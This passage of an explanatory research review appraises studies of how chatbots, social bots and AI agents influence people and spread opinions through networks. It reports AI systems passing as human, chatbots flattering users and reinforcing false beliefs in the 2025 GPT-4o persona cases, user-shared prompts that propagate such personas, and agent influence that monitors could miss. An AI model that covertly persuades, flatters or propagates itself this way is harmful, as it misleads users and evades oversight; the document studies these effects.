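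The evidence for any difference is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. Only the contrast between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The test treated 502 exchanges as independent, but they came from 83 people, about six each. Since an agreeable person tends to be agreeable throughout a conversation, a few such people in one group could have produced much of the gap.

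Participants also judged the assistant differently, although every assistant drew on the same set of arguments. Among people with a positive impression of the assistant, 68 percent of those who had used the disagreeing chatbot mentioned the quality of the assistant's reasoning, while those who had used the other two chatbots more often praised the assistant's friendliness or patience. A chatbot might therefore affect what its users notice in the next person they talk to, but each group in these comparisons had fewer than 20 people.

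The experiment provides no evidence about whether the users' opinions spread. The only contact was an assistant following a script that ended in consensus, and the researchers did not measure the assistant's views. They recorded whether participants agreed or disagreed, but not how often they repeated the chatbot's arguments. Repetition seems likely, because 60 percent of participants said the chatbot helped with the discussion, for instance by giving them background information.

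An earlier experiment did measure the other person's reactions. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 supporters and opponents of gun regulation for online chats. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from the language model GPT-3 for rewording their messages. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged it as a legitimate view, or made the message more polite. Users accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

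These users' partners had no help from the AI, but they rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect their political opponents. Their views on gun policy changed no more than those of people in ordinary chats. This is good evidence that an AI can affect someone through another person's words. It is weaker evidence about the spread of opinions, because the suggestions were designed to change the tone of the messages but not their content. The AI also helped write the messages during the conversation, so users did not have to remember anything or decide to bring it up.

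### Effects on people who did not use the chatbot

No published trial appears to have measured the attitudes of chatbot users' friends or relatives who had not used the chatbot. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one of the few trials that come close, gave parents access to a chatbot and recorded whether their daughters were vaccinated. The daughters had not used the chatbot, but parents can arrange a child's vaccination without changing the child's opinion, so the result is closer to a direct effect on the parents' behaviour.

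A month-long trial in a Chinese hospital traced a chatbot's influence from patients to their doctors and then to the doctors' other patients. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues randomly gave some patients access to the chatbot before their appointments. The trial covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. When the chatbot mentioned medicines, it added a warning about 70 percent of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time.

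The doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction as the advice. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 percent, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from about 23 percent. Of the patients with access, 17 percent used the chatbot. If it affected only those patients, it lowered their chance of a prescription by 27 points and raised their chance of a test by 16.

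To look for spillover, Chen and colleagues also randomly divided the doctors into two groups. In the first group, the chatbot was offered to half of each doctor's patients, and in the second to none. If patients with chatbot advice had changed a doctor's general habits, patients without access should have been treated differently in the first group than in the second. The researchers detected no such difference. Any difference between the two groups of doctors also disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

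The trial found that the chatbot influenced doctors' decisions through their patients, but did not find that this influence spread to the doctors' other patients. One likely reason is that doctors went along with what patients asked for without changing their own opinions, so a doctor who ordered a test because one patient wanted it had no particular reason to order it for the next. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own medical knowledge and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority.

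The doctors also had little exposure. Half of their patients were offered the chatbot and 17 percent of those used it, so only about one patient in twelve arrived with its advice. More frequent requests might eventually change a doctor's habits, just as people may take up a behaviour only after several friends have. The result also comes from a professional relationship in which the contact is the expert. A user's friend will often know no more about a subject than the user does, and may be easier to persuade.

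A similar trial with friends or partners would be practical if researchers asked users to raise the subject. The estimate of 34,000 contacts per group for the overt conversation tested by Velez and colleagues was high largely because it assumed that only one user in five passes the argument on. If every user did so and 30 percent of the effect still survived, contacts' views would shift by about 0.11 standard deviations, and roughly 1,350 contacts per group would be enough. Researchers would still have to find out how often users raise such subjects without being asked, which they could do by surveying a separate group of users, and their friends, a few weeks after the conversation.

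## AI accounts as contacts: an election experiment and a trial on Reddit

In the cases so far, an AI system could reach a user's friends only through the user. On social media, it can also be one of the contacts, as an automated account (a bot) that posts, comments or votes. Such an account might change what a person believes or does, and which other people they listen to. An experiment around the 2024 US election measured both effects. A field trial on Reddit measured how bots affected users' behaviour and looked for effects on the people around them.

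### One correct answer among three

In the election experiment, 1,265 people took part online in October 2024 or in the weeks after the vote. They joined in batches of 10 to 28 and played three rounds. In each round they read a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation, rated how much they believed it on a five-point scale, and explained why. One false statement was that electric and hybrid vehicles made up 30 percent of cars on American roads.

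Participants then saw three other answers and could revise their own. In the control group, all three came from other participants, while in the treatment group, one came from a bot built on ChatGPT. Finally, participants saw six answers, including those three, and chose three of the accounts that gave them to follow. Accounts they followed were more likely to appear in their later rounds.

The bot tailored its answers to each participant. ROC HCI, the University of Rochester laboratory that developed it, says the bot takes account of users' demographics and personalities and draws its facts from an external collection of documents. In the experiment, the collection contained more than 70,000 articles from ten news outlets, ranging from Fox News to MSNBC. The bot predicted which outlets and which style of argument a participant would prefer, then wrote up to four sentences.

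The researchers told the bot whether each statement was true, so its verdict was always correct, but its reasoning was sometimes wrong. In one sample answer, it cited the receding pandemic as evidence that US population trends had recovered since 2020. In another answer to the same statement, it rebutted a different claim about how many states had grown.

Participants who saw the bot's answer moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group. The difference, 0.25 points, is about half a standard deviation of the individual shifts. It was similar for true and false statements, and before and after the election. It was nearly as large for two of the main election issues, inflation and immigration (0.23), as for the less prominent topics (0.28).

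This is good evidence that adding the bot improved people's answers, but it doesn't show that an AI was needed. The control group saw a third participant instead of the bot, and that person might be wrong or cite no sources. A well-informed person with the same articles could have had the same effect as the bot. The experiment also didn't compare the tailored bot with an untailored one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal details added very little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, so the tailoring may not have mattered much here.

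### Whom participants followed

In the treatment group, 70.2 percent of participants followed the bot at least once, but random choice could produce an even higher figure. Participants chose three answers out of six, so someone choosing at random would have a 50 percent chance of following the bot in the first round, and an 87.5 percent chance of following it at least once if they chose afresh in every round. The average belief shifts imply that participants followed the bot in slightly more than half of all rounds. Control participants followed the most accurate person available about as often, so people seem to have treated the bot much like any other contact who gave a good answer.

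Beliefs moved 0.47 points towards the truth in rounds where participants followed the bot and 0.21 points in rounds where they did not. The bot may have convinced participants first, and they then followed it. Participants who already found its answer plausible may also have been more willing both to change their beliefs and to follow it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which contact changed a participant's mind.

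The researchers also claim that the bot changed which humans people chose to follow. They scored each followed contact's original answer from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (fully inaccurate). To keep the bot out of the comparison, they dropped the most accurate of each participant's three contacts in both groups and averaged the other two. The average was about 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group, so the treated participants appeared to have chosen better-informed people.

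Part of this gap probably comes from the measure, which drops each participant's best contact. Suppose a control participant follows three people who score 1, 2 and 3, where lower is better. Dropping the best leaves an average of 2.5. If a participant with the same taste in humans follows the bot in place of one of the three, the bot is dropped as the best contact and both humans stay. Their average is 2.5, 2 or 1.5, depending on whom the bot replaced, or 2 across the three cases. This participant therefore appears to have chosen humans who are half a point better than the control participant's.

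Since participants followed the bot in about half of the rounds, the distortion in this example would create a gap of about 0.27 points, more than half of the 0.46 observed. The real figure depends on how much the answers varied. A fairer test would exclude the bot in the treatment group and a randomly chosen contact in the control group. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that the bot changed people's choice of human contacts is much weaker than the evidence that it changed their answers.

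### Why a change of contacts could last

A bot that corrects a person's answer about petrol prices affects one belief, but if it also changes whom they follow, it affects what they hear about later subjects, even after the bot has gone. A change in contacts can also push someone over an adoption threshold even if the bot persuades none of their friends. In the circle of ten, a person with one persuaded contact out of four did not adopt the new view. If that person replaces one sceptic with a believer, two of the four contacts hold the view and the person adopts it.

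The best evidence that this matters outside the laboratory comes from an experiment on a feed algorithm, which selects the posts that users see. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved attitudes to policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made users 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account.

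These new follows changed what users would see even without the algorithm, because X's chronological feed showed only posts from accounts they followed. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had not (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). The size of this difference is uncertain because only a small part of the sample installed the browser extension used to measure it.

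Users who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in their views. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these users kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, which would explain the difference. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not measure.

Removing contacts can also have lasting effects. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, researchers gave Twitter users an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Their feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5 percent compared with a control group, and this lasted at least six months. By contrast, in the contest between AI models and elite debaters, most of the models' effect had disappeared when participants answered again five to ten months after their conversation.

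Bots might also weaken the ties between people. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) traced retweets among 92,078 Twitter users at the peak of the Black Lives Matter protests in June 2020 and again in September. The more a person's contacts had interacted with bots during the protests, the sparser the ties among those contacts tended to become afterwards. This pattern was strongest among supporters of the movement. Li and colleagues suggest that bots add noise that makes talking to other people less rewarding.

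Their study has the same problem as the Framingham research, because nobody assigned the bots at random. Conversations that attract the most bots may be those that would have broken up soonest anyway, once the news moved on. The detection software labelled 55 percent of the accounts as bots, and some of those may have been very active humans. The result justifies an experiment on human ties, but it doesn't establish that bots damaged them.

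### Suspecting a bot and believing it anyway

The researchers in the election experiment told participants in advance that there might be a bot. At the end, they asked participants whether they had felt at any point that they were interacting with bots. In the treatment group, 51 percent said yes, compared with 22 percent in the control group, which had no bot.

The gap of 29 percentage points means that participants often recognized the bot. The 22 percent suspected a bot without cause, so some of the treated participants would presumably have said yes anyway. People also mistake AI for humans. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared real Reddit discussions with imitations by language models and failed to identify the human conversation in 39 percent of cases. Those who noticed a difference said the AI was polite, did not swear and agreed readily.

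The election bot had a sizeable average effect even though 51 percent of participants suspected it was a bot. The figures don't establish that it persuaded those participants, because the effect could have come entirely from the other 49 percent. They would have had to move about 0.51 points further than the control group, which is twice the overall effect and large but not impossible.

Participants answered the question after all three rounds, which adds to the uncertainty because some may have become suspicious only after revising their answers. Others may have sensed that a bot was present without knowing which answer it had written. Comparing suspicious participants with unsuspicious ones would not remove this uncertainty, since people who are alert to bots may be harder to persuade in general. To do that, researchers would have to tell a random half of participants which answer came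 from an AI, as experiments on disclosure do.

### Awards from a bot on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities by subject, and many of its bots openly identify themselves as bots. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether praise from a bot changes what people do. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave awards to fairly inexperienced users who had recently posted or commented in one of 12 communities, such as those on books, science and personal finance. An award costs the giver about a dollar and puts a badge on the post or comment.

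Each award came with a short private message. One type of account introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop", while the other greeted the recipient like an ordinary user. The message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The two types of account and four reasons for the award made eight treatments, and a control group received nothing. The researchers randomly assigned 2,442 users to these nine conditions, about 270 in each.

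Software also ran the accounts that appeared human, and all the messages followed a fixed template. The trial therefore tested how people respond to the label "bot", not how an AI's abilities compare with a person's. *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious original plan, with messages written by language models and further trials on Wikipedia and the fundraising site DonorsChoose. The researchers also considered having GPT-4 post public comments on Reddit that bystanders could read, but dropped the idea because its comments were generic and repetitive.

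Recipients replied more often to the seemingly human accounts than to the bots, usually to say thanks. Those who heard from a seemingly human account replied less often when told they had won a lottery than when praised for their logic or integrity.

None of the eight awards led recipients to write more or longer posts and comments than the control group did over the next 12 hours. Praise for logic, empathy or morality also did not make recipients' writing more analytical, emotional or moral, though only 545 users wrote enough for the researchers to measure this.

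The trial's most striking result is that an award backfired. Users who won a lottery run by a bot wrote less than the control group (*p* = 0.027 for the number of contributions and 0.009 for their total length), and their writing was less positive in tone. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the award had no effect. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct these values for the number of tests but reported them uncorrected.

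The correction for multiple comparisons matters because the trial had eight treatments and nine measures of activity, content and impact, which allows 72 comparisons with the control group. If the awards had no effect, about 3.6 of those comparisons would have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and four did. Even a correction for only the eight comparisons of text length would raise the smallest p-value from 0.009 to 0.072. There was also no significant difference in activity between lottery awards from bots and those from apparent humans, so there is little reason to attribute the decline to the bot label. The safest reading is that the awards had no detectable effect on activity in either direction.

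### Did anything spread to other users?

To look for spillover, the researchers recorded how many votes and replies the recipients' later posts and comments received, and how long the replies were. The only significant difference from the control group was that users received more votes on later posts and comments after an apparently human account praised their moral integrity (*p* = 0.048). Oda and colleagues note that this effect disappears under stricter testing.

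The trial therefore found no convincing evidence of spillover, which is unsurprising given that there was no clear direct effect to spread. It also measured spillover only through votes and replies, which reflect how much attention the recipient attracted, but not whether other users became more active, gave awards themselves or changed their minds.

The null results do not rule out an effect as small as that of Facebook's voting banner, which the trial could not have detected. From a pilot study, the researchers calculated that about 250 users per condition would be enough to detect differences of around 0.3 standard deviations. The trial would probably have detected a gain that large if behaviour on Reddit were as steady as the pilot suggested. But activity comes in bursts, and some recipients may never have opened the message, so the trial could have missed even a gain of that size.

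*How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (2022) did find an effect from awards in an earlier experiment. After researchers anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 users, those users wrote longer posts and posted more often. The effect was strongest among newer members. The earlier experiment concentrated its sample on one treatment, so it had a better chance of detecting a modest effect. Reddit also withdrew its award system in 2023 and later brought back a more commercial one, which may have made awards less meaningful. Recipients may also see an award with a personal message as an attempt to start a private conversation.

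A single award is also a weak test of contagion because each Reddit user heard from only one account, once. Writing about an earlier experiment with Twitter bots, the website of USC ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, quoted Emilio Ferrara as saying the results implied that several bots sharing the same content would work better than one account with many followers, which fits complex contagion.

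The researchers decided against enlarging the sample, because they had not asked users for consent and the awards did not seem to benefit anyone. Reddit had also become less tolerant of bots. Six months into the trial, it "shadow banned" two of the apparently human accounts, hiding their activity from other users.

### Two very different contacts

| | Election experiment | Reddit experiment |
|---|---|---|
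| Participants | 1,265 people who had agreed to take part | 2,442 users who did not know about the study |
| What the automated account did | Gave a correct, tailored answer in each round | Gave one award with a fixed message |
| Period measured | Three rounds of one online session | Mainly the 12 hours after the award |
| Direct effect | Beliefs moved 0.25 points further towards the truth | No increase in activity |
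| Effect involving other people | Possibly a different choice of contacts | No convincing change in votes or replies |

The Reddit trial is far more realistic than the election experiment, since its users were on the site for their own reasons and could ignore the award. The election experiment required everyone to read the bot's answer and to follow three contacts, so it probably exaggerates how much attention an AI account would get on a real platform, much as survey experiments exaggerate how much attention people pay to chatbots.

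The two results are nevertheless compatible. The election bot supplied relevant information about a question that participants had just tried to answer, whereas the awards gave people little reason to write more. The difference in results reflects what the accounts offered more than whether people accept influence from AI. Neither study ran long enough to test the kind of persistence that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. In the election experiment, a "follow" affected at most two more rounds.

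Neither study measured whether a bot's influence on one person's beliefs spread to people who had never encountered the bot. The election experiment couldn't measure this because everyone in the treatment group saw a bot, but a small change to its design would have made it possible. The researchers could have shown the bot to only half the members of each treatment batch, let everyone discuss the same statement for several rounds, and then compared the half that didn't see it with participants in batches without a bot.

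## AI agents as members of human groups

In the election experiment, participants saw the answers of at most one bot in each round. As AI agents join work chats and online communities, they may make up a third or half of the other members a person encounters. More agents might add more of the same influence, or they might change how a group comes to agree. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* by varying the share of agents in groups of 24. Their experiment measured how people and AI contacts influence each other, and it also allowed wording to spread indirectly, through partners who had picked it up from someone else.

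### Forty rounds with one shape

The researchers recruited 127 people from Chinese universities and filled the remaining places in the groups with AI agents. Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the members at random, and each partner described the figure in one English sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were.

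Members were given no vocabulary, so they could reach a shared description only through these exchanges. Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between all members' final descriptions, with a maximum score of 1. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a mid-sized model that can read images.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final agreement | Compared with the all-human group |
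|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. The lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" with 3 agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. A separate AI model rated, from 0 to 1, how much each description compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with 3 agents, where the group was mostly human, and 0.05 with 18, where it was mostly AI. People in the mostly AI group also said they agreed less with the description their group had settled on.

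Chen and colleagues traced which members had first spread the words that lasted. In the group with one-third agents, the agents' score was 60.7 percent. The score is already adjusted for the number of agents, so equal influence per member would give 50 percent, not the 33.3 percent share of the group that the researchers use for comparison. The average agent therefore contributed roughly one and a half times as much as the average person. The agents had less influence on the underlying ideas, such as whether the figure is an animal or a set of triangles. Their score for ideas was about 36 percent in that group, and reached 100 percent when agents made up three-quarters of the group.

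### Many copies of one model

Before anyone had interacted, the agents' descriptions resembled each other far more than people's did, because all the agents used the same model. In the first 20 rounds, the agents also adjusted their wording to their partners less than people did.

A person in a group with 18 agents meets an agent in about 78 percent of rounds and reads a similar geometric description at nearly every such meeting. The other five people start with more varied descriptions, so no single alternative spreads. In a complex contagion, a second contact adds credibility partly because two people may have reached the same view separately, which is not true of two copies of one model.

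In groups with only three agents, most of the agents' partners were people, and the agents moved further towards the people's original wording than the people moved towards the agents' (0.82 against 0.58 on the researchers' distance measure). With so few agents, that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.135). In the groups with more agents, people moved further than agents did, and the differences were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people settle on a human description, that neither side fully adapts when the share of agents is intermediate, and that people adopt the agents' wording when the share is high.

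After the game, people reviewed nine of their own exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were 0.46 points less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI. They were more willing when the description was close to the group's average. In the mostly AI group, people were more willing to adopt wording they attributed to an AI than wording they attributed to a person. Chen and colleagues describe this as resistance that gradually yields to pressure to conform.

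The evidence that people yielded is weak. It comes from comparing groups with different shares of agents, and the group where the preference reversed had only six people. The resistance may also have another explanation. The researchers did not randomly label partners as human or AI, so people may have rejected some descriptions because they seemed stilted, and guessed "AI" for the same reason.

### More persistent agents and a weaker model

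Chen and colleagues also changed the agents' behaviour while keeping their share at one third. Instructing the agents to keep their wording stable reduced agreement by a further 9.6 percent but more than doubled the ratio of their influence on ideas to their influence on words. Instructing them to copy their partners more did not significantly change agreement, and it reduced this ratio by 43 percent.

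Switching to a weaker model made a much bigger difference. In a group with one-third agents, agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725, slightly higher than in the all-human group, when the agents ran on a version about a quarter of the size. Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller model could not keep its wording consistent from round to round, so people converged among themselves. The percentages at which agreement fell and recovered are therefore specific to one model. Agents built on today's leading models, which are far more capable than either version, might shift a group while making up a smaller share of it.

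### One group for each condition

The 127 participants exactly fill the human places in eight groups, so Chen and colleagues ran each of the five shares and each of the three variations once. Their statistical tests treat members as separate observations, although the game is designed for members of a group to influence one another. A different 24 people might have found a catchier description and agreed more closely without any agents, so the 8 percent gain from three agents is weak evidence that a few agents help. The fall at intermediate shares is more believable because it appeared in all four groups where the larger model controlled a third or half of the members.

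The result is also harder to interpret because the agreement score averages over all 276 possible pairs of members. In the half-and-half group, 144 of those pairs consist of a person and an agent. If people and agents each agreed among themselves but used different descriptions from each other, the score would fall even though nobody was confused. In the group with 18 agents, 153 pairs consist of two agents and only 15 of two people. Since the agents resembled each other from the start, that group could score high even if the people changed little. The separate measure of who moved towards whom is better evidence that people took up the agents' wording.

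### From naming a shape to holding an opinion

People change their name for a tangram much more easily than they change a political opinion. Participants in the game had no prior view on the figure and no friends who would mind what they called it, and they were paid to agree.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested groups of agents on questions on which people have views. They put 127 British and American participants in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it throughout. For the rest, the two supporters changed sides during the conversation.

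On factual questions, three opponents who agreed with each other changed participants' opinions fastest and most. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Three opponents also produce more opposing arguments than one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their agreement from that of hearing more arguments.

Some participants noticed that the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure, and became more certain of their original view. The agents' similarity probably helped them in the tangram game, but it could make them less persuasive in a political discussion.

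### Turning choices into thresholds

Under random pairing, any member can meet any other, but in most social networks people hear mainly from their own contacts. Whether a behaviour spreads then depends on people's adoption thresholds, meaning how many of their contacts must adopt it before they do. Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimated these thresholds for people and for AI agents in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, and simulated how behaviour spreads when both share a network.

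The estimates come from choice experiments about a carbon-capture policy and a messaging app. Respondents chose between options whose features varied, including how many of their friends had already adopted, and the researchers used these choices to work out how much each feature mattered. The threshold is the share of friends who must have adopted for adopting to become as attractive as not adopting.

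Suppose a messaging app is 2 points short of being worth installing for Priya when none of her friends use it, and each tenth of her friends who join adds half a point. She installs it once 40 percent of them have, because that adds the missing 2 points. If the app were worth installing without any friends on it, she would install it regardless of what they did. If it were 6 points short, she would not install it even if all her friends did, because they would add only 5 points.

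Hitz and colleagues had language models answer as survey respondents. Across the five models they tested, the agents tended to have lower thresholds for adopting a behaviour than people did. People's thresholds formed two clusters, whereas the agents' were mostly low, so fewer agents were holdouts who can stop a behaviour from spreading.

In the example's arithmetic, a low threshold can come from liking the product more or from giving more weight to what friends do. There is separate evidence that models give more weight to others than people do. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 openly available models take the place of 341 participants in the election experiment and read the same answers from other people. In 11 of the 12 models, changes of opinion followed those answers more closely than the participants' changes had. The average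 correlation was 0.47 for models that answer directly and 0.37 for models that reason first, compared with about 0.32 for people. Proma and colleagues connect this to language models' known tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to.

These agents were easily led, which seems to contradict the result of the tangram game, in which agents changed less than people. Both findings can be true, because an agent that readily follows its contacts will barely change if most of them are copies that already write what it writes. The three agents in the tangram game changed a lot when grouped with 21 people. Readiness to follow could therefore make agents easy to influence in a mostly human group and hard to influence in a mostly AI one.

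### How one agent can restart a stalled spread

A small invented network shows how a low threshold affects people who have not changed. Amir, Bea, Cem, Dina, Emil and Fay live in a row of houses and talk only with their next-door neighbours. Cem adopts something new only if at least three-quarters of his neighbours have, while everyone else needs half.

Amir starts using a new app. Bea has two neighbours, Amir and Cem, and she installs the app because half of them now use it. One of Cem's two neighbours has now adopted it, which is not enough for him. Dina, Emil and Fay never see a neighbour use the app, and the spread ends with two adopters.

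If an AI agent with a threshold of one quarter replaces Cem, it adopts the app once Bea does. One of Dina's two neighbours is then an adopter, so Dina installs the app. Emil follows for the same reason, and then Fay, whose only neighbour is Emil. The number of people using the app rises from two to five, although none of the five has become easier to persuade.

The agent's position matters as much as its threshold. An agent in Emil's place would have changed nothing, because the spread would still have stopped at Cem.

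Hitz and colleagues simulated the same process in 18 real friendship networks from schools, giving each member a threshold from the choice experiments. They ran the simulation 155,520 times, varying the conditions under which an idea or product spread. When agents running on GPT-3.5 filled 20 percent of the positions, adoption was 1.14 times as high as without agents in one of the two settings and 2.22 times as high in the other. Results from the small network suggest that such factors can differ so widely partly because an agent adds much more adoption where holdouts would otherwise block the spread than where nearly everyone would have adopted anyway.

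These simulations take their thresholds from data, but they model the spread by assuming that people's friendships stay the same and that an AI neighbour has as much influence as a human one. The tangram players' reluctance to adopt wording they attributed to an AI gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. If Dina ignored what the neighbouring agent was using, only Amir and Bea would have the app, as before. The agents were also playing survey respondents, whereas an agent deployed on a real platform would have its own instructions about what to adopt or promote. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the two factors are a poor guide to what current models would do.

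The result suggests that if AI accounts adopt a behaviour more readily than people do, and if people treat them as ordinary contacts, a modest number of agents could spread it past people who would have stopped it. An experiment could test the second condition by telling a random half of participants that some of the friends who have adopted the behaviour are AI agents.

### Networks with no people in them

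Some researchers study persuasion in networks made up entirely of AI agents, because recruiting whole networks of people is slow and expensive. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulations on five networks copied from Twitter, with 18 to 42 members each. All the agents in a simulation used the same model, one of four from OpenAI and Google. Over ten rounds, either one agent argued for a policy statement or two agents argued opposite sides of it, while the others could post, comment, repost or do nothing. After each round, the researchers measured the other agents' stances on a scale from 0 to 1.

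When two persuaders competed, an agent received about 50 messages directly from each over the ten rounds. Messages in favour of the statement were associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards it, and messages against it with a shift of 0.22 to 0.32 away from it. Agents that had not been told to persuade also passed arguments on. Relayed arguments against the statement were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053 in all four models, while relayed arguments in favour had a detectable effect in only two.

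This is the step from recipient to contact that has been hard to measure in human trials. A simulation can track it because the software records who saw which message and from whom. Only 0.18 percent of the agents' messages announced a reversal of opinion, so someone reading the posts alone would have missed most of the changes. Anyone monitoring AI accounts that talk to each other could miss influence in the same way, as could researchers who hope to detect it among people from their posts.

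The simulations provide much less evidence about how far an argument would spread among people. With a single persuader, most agents in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader's side, but agents that received more messages did not move more. This may be because the researchers gave agents nearer the persuader more favourable opinions to begin with, so those that received the most messages had the least room to move. This choice also built homophily into the network. The researchers did not randomly assign which agents saw messages, so the results show only an association between messages and changes in opinion.

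With two persuaders, the average opinion ended up close to the one the model gave when asked about the policy outside the network. The outcome may therefore reveal more about the model's default views than about how opinions spread in a human community, whose members are not copies of one person with a common default.

The researchers did not compare their agents with people. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a single opinion update in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 British participants their opinions on subjects such as basic income before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then each played the part of every participant.

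When the six models were given a participant's real starting opinion, five showed no significant overall lean in their predictions of the participant's final opinion. But all six changed their answers more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. When the models had to generate the starting opinion themselves from the participant's age, personality and other details, they could not reliably predict the final opinion.

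Hitz and colleagues treat a difference between agents and people as a finding, but in a simulation that uses agents as substitutes for people, that difference is an error. Errors carry over from each round to the next, and Pohl and colleagues call the likely result "simulation drift". Starting the agents with real people's opinions would not prevent it, because by the second round they would be working from opinions that a model had produced.

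## Chatbot personas that users passed on to others in 2025

In spring 2025, some people began posting texts online on behalf of personas that had appeared in their long conversations with ChatGPT. Some also shared prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. This is the closest known case to a chatbot spreading its influence through its users. The evidence comes mostly from public posts, which show what users passed on but rarely how their conversations began or what readers did next.

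### What users posted

The fullest description is *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post by Adele Lopez (2025) on the forum LessWrong. She searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of user accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She called the characters "spiral personas" because their texts repeatedly mentioned spirals, along with recursion, awakening and the AI's own consciousness.

Users typically reported that their AI had "awakened" in early or mid April, almost always while they were using GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In May they introduced the persona on Reddit, and posts about it gradually replaced posts about their earlier interests. By July some were posting only text that their chatbot had written, and were copying replies back and forth so that two chatbots could converse.

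Many users also took on a project. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to call up such a persona in any chatbot. Others wrote "spores", which describe one specific persona so that a user can continue it in a new chat or on another company's model. Projects also included new forums, manifestos and campaigns for AI rights. Lopez later estimated in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026) that about 30 percent of cases led to a project.

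In a reply to Lopez's post, the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that anyone who believed a sentient being was in trouble might post strange texts to help it. Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. She thought some of the cases were harmless friendships but most were harmful, mainly because the chatbot reinforced false beliefs.

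One person who was involved from April to late June described boundless energy and a feeling that the AI had merged with their mind. They learned to get out of this state by reminding themselves that the AI would agree with any statement, however absurd. Lopez reports that another person had believed for six months that their AI might be conscious, and changed their mind after a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged what ChatGPT had told them.

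### How many people were involved

Lopez had recorded 115 cases by September 2025 and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. OpenAI said that spring that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even 50,000 cases would be one user in 10,000. The guess is very rough, because Lopez had searched only about half of the relevant Reddit communities on one list and her count left out people who never posted. Perhaps 30 percent of the accounts were new, and some of their owners may have had other accounts. She also named drug use, mental health conditions and an interest in mysticism as predictors, but she had no comparison group, so she could not show that these were more common in the cases she recorded than among other users.

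A large number of posts is also poor evidence of spread. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a message on a forum for AI agents. The message asked every agent to post in a particular section and pass the request on. The section filled with posts, but seven bots posting at equal rates wrote most of them, and activity soon declined when they stopped. The researchers found no evidence that agents who picked up the message had passed it to others.

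### Why the personas appeared

GPT-4o may have had a tendency to produce this persona. Lopez found that the vast majority of cases started with GPT-4o, and that it took up the themes with little encouragement. Some users were upset to find strangers publishing insights they had thought were their own, which suggests that similar texts arose independently. But GPT-4o answered about 65 percent of ChatGPT queries, according to a figure Lopez cites, so it would have appeared in many cases even if every model were equally likely to produce the persona. At least one case seems to have involved only the Chinese model DeepSeek.

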